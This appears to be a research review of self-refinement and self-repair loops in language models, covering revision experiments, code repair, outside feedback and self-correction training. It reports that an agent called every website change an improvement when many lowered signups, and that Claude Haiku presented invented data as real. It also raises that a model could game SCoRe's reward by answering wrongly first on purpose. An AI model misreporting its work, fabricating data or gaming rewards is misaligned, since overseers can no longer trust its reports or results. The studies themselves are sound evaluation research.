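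An experiment that measures how much criticism adds also has to account for the extra work in each revision. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, did this with seven recent models. Each wrote code to download and analyse a dataset of its choice, along with a short paper. A grader model scored the project against 26 criteria and commented on them, and the writer then revised it twice. Every model worked with every grader, including itself, three times.

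Alexander also had the writers revise twice without feedback, with the same number of tool calls and the same amount of time. In another condition, they got all the tool calls and time in one session and submitted once. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the six models other than the writer.

| Writer | First submission | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback | One long session |
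|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |

Excluding Haiku, the average score rose by about 11 points with feedback and 8 without it, so roughly two-thirds of the gain came from the chance to keep working. Four writers scored within three points as well in one long session as they did when revising with feedback, although each had only three such sessions. Gemini did much worse with one long session, perhaps because it stopped after using about half its tool calls.

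Haiku gained the most from feedback because it often broke a rule by presenting invented data as real. As a result, 15 of its 21 first submissions scored zero, and without feedback it kept inventing data. Haiku's own feedback also helped. Its final projects scored 36% when it had graded its own work, compared with 45% when Opus 5.5 had graded it. This gain from self-feedback is large, but it comes from only three runs.

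Most of the feedback in this experiment came from other models and included a report on which scripts had run, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-criticism. The scores are also imprecise. When a grader scored the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the score changes in the last round were no larger than the grader's own variation. A high score also didn't mean that the analysis was right. When Alexander replaced a paper's main finding with a wrong one, the paper's average score fell only from 95% to 92%.

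### Harder questions and later rounds

Alexander's writers were given the grading criteria, which people asking for a better essay rarely provide. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested revision without them, giving 34 models 1,000 problems that included bar exam essays, humanities essays and mathematics. GPT-4.1 judged each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise up to four times or stop earlier.

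The pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. In law, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

When the prompt included the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.7% to 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a fault but struggle to find it. This is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the difference. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion could reveal part of the answer as well as point to a fault.

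Answers can also get worse without lowering a strict pass rate. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate stayed at about 8% for the first two revisions, but the share of individual criteria it met fell from 45% to 44% and then to 33%. In the second revision, it stopped meeting 43% of the criteria it had met before and started meeting 14% of those it had missed. After the first answer, its reasoning also became about 70% shorter and consisted mostly of checking whether the existing answer was consistent instead of trying another approach.

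When revision helps, most of the gain comes early. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 points on average and the second added 5. *GIER* (2025), which tested a refinement method on three tasks that require a model to justify its answers, found that most of the improvement came in rounds 1 to 3. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that gains usually levelled off by the second or third round. In that study, refinement helped with mathematics but had mixed results on open-ended tasks. The researchers attribute the mixed results partly to the lack of a clear signal about what to correct.

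Stories seem to follow the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote a story and another scored and criticised it. The scores jumped after the first rewrite and then rose slowly. However, the critic was told that the new story was a revision and was asked whether it was an improvement. As with the rising self-scores on essays, we would need independent readers to judge whether the stories got better.

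### Longer texts and lost variety

Revision often makes texts longer. The median paper in Alexander's experiment grew from about 3,600 words to 3,900 and then 4,300. Longer answers can cover more but be less focused. On questions about privacy policies, GIER's answers included more of the relevant sentences with every round, but a growing share of what they included was irrelevant.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tracked length and repetition across twelve versions of scientific ideas. Each prompt contained only the latest version and a short instruction, such as "Improve it" or "Make this idea more novel and surprising". They measured novelty as the share of two- and three-word phrases that hadn't appeared in earlier versions. When told to be more novel, Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.84 for novelty in the last version, while its text had grown to about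 four times its original length. Llama 3.1 8B's text grew to more than 16 times its original length, but its novelty fell below 0.09. Repeated revision therefore doesn't have to make text repetitive, at least with stronger models.

New phrases don't necessarily mean new ideas, and a text can also become better by changing very little. In Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve the content. There was no separate criticism. The researchers measured the edit distance between successive versions as a share of the text's length, and fitted this curve to the average:

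Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first revision changed about 6% of the text. Later revisions changed less, approaching a floor of 0.7%, and the gap above that floor shrank by about 60% each round. At temperature 0, every abstract eventually came back from a revision unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and chose the last version every time. Its average clarity scores were 4.0 out of 5 for the originals, 4.7 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the last. No human judges checked these results.

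Wu and colleagues interpret the settling as movement towards text the model prefers. The small edits show that GPT-5.5 found little more to change, but they don't show that the abstracts became more alike. One could test this by giving the model several differently written abstracts of the same paper and measuring whether the final versions were more alike than the originals.

Other evidence on style comes from single revisions of human writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared the vocabulary of essays before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when the distribution of words is unchanged. People revising their own essays mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When Claude Haiku revised the same drafts with expert feedback, the average was 0.476. Models also used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns. Essays by different people could become more alike if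 the same model revises them, but a large change in vocabulary doesn't by itself show this.

Models' stories already lack variety before self-refinement. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by a wide range of models resembled each other more than stories by people did. Stories by larger models, and by models with more training after the initial text-prediction stage, varied less. To show that self-refinement makes stories more similar, researchers would therefore also have to compare the first drafts.

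Published writing hasn't clearly become less varied, either. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. After language models arrived, vocabulary became more varied and variation in sentence length hardly changed, although shared four-word phrases became about 10% more common. The paper suggests that writers use the models unevenly and edit the results. The CHI papers are therefore good evidence about how people write with models, but weak evidence about what happens when a model revises its own writing without human editing.

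None of these experiments directly tests whether self-refinement reduces variety. A suitable test would collect many first drafts for the same prompt, rewrite each one with and without criticism, and compare how similar the drafts were before and after rewriting.

### Repairing a program or starting again

Self-criticism can break working code. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* applied Self-Refine to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that it often lowered the share of programs that passed the tests. The critic models reported faults in correct programs, and the model revising the code introduced bugs while trying to fix them. This happened even when the same model wrote and critiqued the code. Smaller critics made the problem worse and increased the total cost because their feedback led to so many revisions.

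Javaji and colleagues saw an even sharper decline in code for data analysis. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B did best with their first versions, and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The prompts no longer included the original task, so a model could easily remove something the tests required. This is a good reason to keep the task in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about loops that already keep it there.

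When tests are available, a loop can revise only the programs that fail. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) studied how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs on four sets of programming problems, in Python and Java. Each model wrote five programs per problem and then tried to repair those that failed.

Whether a repair succeeded depended mostly on the problem. Recovery had a correlation of 0.71 with whether any of the five first programs passed, and 0.31 with the share of tests that the failed program itself had passed. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same problem had passed, but in those cases the user already had a working program and didn't need the repair. Repair would be most valuable when all five attempts had failed, but it rarely worked in those cases.

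The first repair attempt brought 53% of the total gain in tests passed. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same wrong program for ten attempts when the model was given only a critique, and about 49% did when it was given the full history. Adding the history didn't improve recovery, and on the competition problems it lowered recovery by 7.5 percentage points. The loop seems to maintain a strong preference for a wrong answer. To say that the loop amplified that preference, we would also need to know how often fresh samples produce the same program.

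*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured how much a failed program in the prompt hurts a model's retries. Verma gave small Qwen2.5-Coder models up to eight retries on 378 basic programming problems, changing only the contents of the retry prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Prompt for each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
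| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Task, failed program and a notice that it failed | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Task, failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with the model diagnosing the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when it repaired its program using test results than when it didn't retry, but 6.1 points lower than when it simply tried again. When the models saw their failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Writing a diagnosis first reduced the copying, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh. At 7B, the differences between the retry methods were not statistically significant.

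Verma argues that a failed program does less harm when it is closer to correct, so stronger models lose less by building on it. The results of the same experiment with DeepSeek-Coder models fit this explanation. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) also found that fresh sampling beat written reflection for programs that control robots. Reflection recovered 56.0% of failures and took more time and tokens.

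Somewhat larger models can do better with repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to four repairs, guided by error messages, with five fresh samples on 164 Python problems, and concluded that repair always used fewer tokens. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the token count for fresh sampling includes all five samples for every problem. The last column estimates the most tokens fresh sampling would have used if it had also stopped at the first success, assuming that all samples used the same number of tokens and that the first one passed as often as the first attempt in the repair runs.

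| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by fresh samples | Tokens, repair | Tokens, five samples | Tokens, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

On this estimate, fresh sampling would have used less compute for all four models, though repair solved a few more problems for two of them. The two methods used different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for fresh samples, so we can't attribute the differences in success to the error messages alone.

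The success of self-repair also depends on the kind of error. Arimbur found that, across seven models, repair fixed about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong output. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) likewise found that logic errors were the hardest to fix. In that experiment, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over the rounds, while the other models levelled off early.

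## What changes when the feedback comes from outside the loop?

An error message gives a model information that it didn't have when it wrote the program. Self-feedback rarely does, because the writer and critic share the same weights. If a false belief led the model to write a sentence, the same belief will often lead it to approve it. An outside source can help by making different mistakes from the writer. Suppose two critics each miss 40% of errors. Together they miss only 16% if their misses are unrelated, but still 40% if they miss the same errors.

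An outside source can also supply facts. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the answer. A judge model that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. A more capable judge could not have found that range in the reply alone.

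The least independent source of outside feedback is the same model in a fresh conversation, without the context in which it wrote the text. A different model lacks that context too, and also has different weights. A tool or test shows what happens when a program runs, regardless of any model's judgment, and a person or a reference answer can supply the right result. More independent feedback isn't always better, since a weak model from another company may find fewer errors than the model that wrote the text would.

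### A fresh conversation or a different model

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the smallest step away from the loop. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors, such as crediting a software standard to the wrong company. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, with three runs of each. Precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted one, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines them:

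F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(The F1 column averages the scores of individual reviews, so it differs slightly from what the formula gives for the other two columns.)

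The fresh review significantly beat a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review there was not significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a significant lead over the single review. Song later excluded one run of the single review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, so they may not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the lead would be significant.

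The remaining evidence is also weak. The fresh review's F1 was 37.2% in the first run but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the others. The scoring program compared keywords from the reports with Korean descriptions of the errors, but the fresh review's reports were in English, while the same-conversation reports were in Korean. A second review seems to work better in a fresh conversation than in the original one, but we don't know that it works better than one careful review in the original conversation.

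In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same texts to models from other companies. Given only the text, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, not significantly above Claude's 28.6% in a fresh conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reached 27.0%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 did find partly different errors. In one run, Claude found 56 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85, or 57%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found only 64, or 43%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently, we would expect them to find about 96 between them:

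150 · (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 · 0.427) ≈ 96

So the two models' misses overlapped, perhaps because some errors are hard for any model to find. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the 4-point difference was not significant. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model.

### Who decides whether a change is progress?

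In many tasks, a reviewer can't judge success from the text alone. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent edit a website to increase signups. Simulated users responded to features such as the page's size, the number of steps and how clear the button was, but the agent had no access to the simulation. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change, which the loop kept or undid.

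Park and Choi varied only how the loop decided whether to keep a change. One loop relied on the agent's own report. Another used a stronger model, which read all the files and the exact changes but didn't see the signups. A third kept a change only if measured signups rose. The table combines three repetitions of each loop, with signups averaged. The site started with 33 signups.

| Basis for the decision | Changes kept | Kept without real improvement | Best signups | Final signups |
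|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 10 (56%) | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger judge | 9 of 18 | 4 (44%) | 100 | 87 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113 | 113 |

The zero in the last row follows from the rule, so only the other rows are findings. They show a result worse than stagnation, because all 14 of those changes had lowered signups. The agent described every change as an improvement, so a loop that relied on its descriptions kept everything. The judge was more critical, but it approved a restyled header and a list of benefits that reduced signups by 23, and it rejected three of the eight changes that helped.

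In a control task, success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as including an email field and keeping the text between 40 and 80 words. The same judge kept no useless changes on this task, while half the changes kept on the basis of the agent's own report were useless. The judge's earlier mistakes therefore came more from missing evidence than from poor judgement. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because its users follow a formula that no model could know. Conventional wisdom about web design presumably has some basis in how real people behave.

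Measurement helped mainly by letting the loop discard bad changes. When the agent learned only whether the loop had kept its change, and not the number of signups, the final average was 110 instead of 113. There were only three repetitions, so seeing the number of signups may still have had a small effect.

An outside measure can also be too narrow. Removing the email verification step raised signups, so it counted as progress in the measured loop. The judge's objection that this would only add unverified users is reasonable if the site's owner wants real customers.

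### Which failing test to show

When a program fails many tests, the failure shown to the model affects how well it repairs the program. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected many inputs that exposed the same bug and showed the model one of them. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, where three models averaged 76.0% before repair, showing the longest failing input raised the pass rate by 9.1 points, and showing the shortest raised it by 13.2. On hard problems, where the models started at 10.5%, the gains were 2.2 and 4.0 points. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the gains were nearly the same, at 7.2 and 7.6 points. Short inputs probably help because the model has less to trace before it reaches the fault.

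How the feedback describes a failure also affects how many programs pass. In another test on hard problems, 28.1% of first programs passed. The rate rose to 32.0% when the model saw the input with the expected and actual outputs, and to 36.2% when the feedback instead presented the same failure as a broken rule, such as "a sorted list must never decrease".

PGS is a loop based on these findings. A model writes rules that any correct program must obey, and the loop drops any rule that contradicts the examples in the task. The model then invents inputs, and the loop runs the program on them and returns the shortest input that makes the program break a rule as feedback. With DeepSeek-R1 32B, this raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method.

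The same model wrote the programs and the rules. Results were no better when other models wrote the rules (76.1% and 74.9%), so the independent feedback that helped seems to have come from running the program. He and colleagues argue that checking is easier than writing, and on 100 problems the model's verification was right 87% of the time, compared with 63% for its programs. But a model that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in both the program and the rules, and the examples will expose only some of these mistakes.

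### Correct feedback that fails to help

Feedback based on a reference answer improved the translations in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that such gains are smaller than they should be. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, worked on nine sets of questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models had up to ten rounds and revised only wrong answers, so they couldn't lose right ones.

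Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Detailed feedback helped much more than just telling the model its answer was wrong. On the 2024 AIME, for instance, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than without it. Still, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below what they would have scored on that test if they had used all the good feedback.

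Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the Claude version and the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and correct feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. The 100% figures include results on the AIME, which has only 30 problems, so those results cover few cases.

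Tests found no cause for the models' resistance to feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not resist more, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Some of these failures may not be resistance, since a model can accept a correct explanation of its mistake and still be unable to do the calculation. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on an artificial task that applied hexadecimal rules to multiplication, which looks more like inability than resistance.

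Repetition was part of the problem, however. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong. When the researchers drew 25 new answers and removed those already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

### Reports that make the work worse

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak studied the opposite failure, in which a model acts on bad feedback. Two small open models answered prompts from IFEval and revised their answers in response to feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the answers but not the instructions. A program measured the share of requirements the answers met, which fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. When Gemini could see the instructions, the share rose to about 93%.

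The experiment ran for a single round on three datasets and included a control in which the model received only an instruction to revise. On HaluEval, a dataset of factual questions, the judge without the full material saw the question but not the source text. On GSM8K, it saw the solution but not the problem.

| After one round | IFEval, requirements met | HaluEval, right answers | GSM8K, right answers |
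|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Their proposed explanation is that imprecise reports cause unnecessary edits. On IFEval, reports from the judge that lacked the instructions led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as faults, and the other 146 broke as side effects of edits elsewhere. When the models were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. On GSM8K, the pressure to revise alone did the most damage, perhaps because a finished calculation has no requirements for the model to reread.

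This account fits the data, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers' original prediction about which reports would help most on IFEval failed, and they noticed the link with precision only afterwards. They then confirmed it on the other two datasets, but each test compared only three kinds of report, including the perfect one. The harm is better established, because it recurred with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and when Gemini saw the user's request with only the specific requirements removed, as might happen if those were in a system prompt.

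In Song's experiment, by contrast, withholding the original request did no clear harm. Most of the planted errors were probably visible in the text itself, and nobody revised anything in response to the reports.

Models fail to use correct feedback yet follow wrong feedback because they can spoil a correct answer just by changing it, but to fix a wrong answer they must work out the right one.

### Training a model to correct itself

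Another approach uses outside information to update the model's weights during training, so that the model can later correct itself without that information. The obvious method is to train the model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests two versions of this method and a new one, SCoRe, with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The last two columns give the repair and damage rates.

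| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Imitation fell short for two reasons. First, the examples contain the old model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. In one test, the trained model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model may learn to leave its answers unchanged. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, the model trained on pairs stopped changing any answer from wrong to right or the reverse.

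In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This solves the first problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes. It doesn't solve the second, because the model can get as much reward on the training problems by giving the best possible first answer and repeating it as by correcting a mistake.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards right second answers while holding the first answers close to those of the original model, so that the model learns to treat the two attempts differently. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, is

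r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns a reward of 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. A model could in principle earn more by deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. The mathematics results show no sign of this, because first answers also improved.

Most of SCoRe's advantage over the untrained model comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the accuracy gain from the first answer to the second. Majority voting over 32 answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers and their 16 corrections raised it by 10.5. The researchers trained for only one round of correction, so later rounds may work less well.

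Later work has simplified the training and focused more on checking. *PAG* (2025) has the model judge its own answer and try again only if it judges the answer wrong, which removes the need for two training stages. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) still first trains the model to imitate constructed corrections, so that it learns to alternate between solving and checking, and then applies reinforcement learning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to check its answers also makes it better at producing them. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to do without the reference answers that most of these methods need to compute rewards.

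Training of this kind doesn't necessarily teach a model when to accept an objection. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had other models challenge the answers of Qwen3 8B. Qwen ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was initially right and the challenger was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when the reverse was true. It dropped its answers too readily, whether or not the challenger was right. SCoRe and training for accuracy alone improved its first answers but not this tendency.

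Their alternative has the model answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, rule on the argument and answer again. An external answer key shows which objections are valid and determines the rewards, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for refusing a valid correction. When challenged by eleven leading models, Qwen trained this way gave up its right answers about 25 percentage points less often than versions with ordinary training. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 36 points.

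### When to stop, and what to revise

The writer's own satisfaction is a poor reason to stop or continue. In one of Park and Choi's runs that relied on the agent's report, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles and then fell to 91 in the next three, while the agent reported six improvements. A loop with an outside measure can save the best version so far and stop after several attempts fail to beat it. Without such a measure, a low cap on rounds limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the IFEval loop with the uninformed judge, the score fell 17 points, 12 of them in the first round.

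The choice of what to revise depends on how often the critic's objections are right. Assuming again that the repair and damage rates, r and d, hold for the flagged answers, revising them raises accuracy only if P, the share of them that really are wrong, is large enough:

P > d / (r + d)

For the untrained Gemini model in the table, revision helps only if P, the share of revised answers that were initially wrong, exceeds 76%. Only 47% of its first answers were wrong, so revising all of them, or a random selection, lowers accuracy. For the SCoRe model the threshold is 14%, and 40% of its first answers were wrong, so revising every answer still improves its accuracy. Using a reliable test to choose which answers to revise brings P close to 100%.

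If an answer keeps failing, more explanation may not help. Jiang and colleagues' results favour sampling new answers and excluding those that have already failed, which also stops the model from returning to its preferred mistake.
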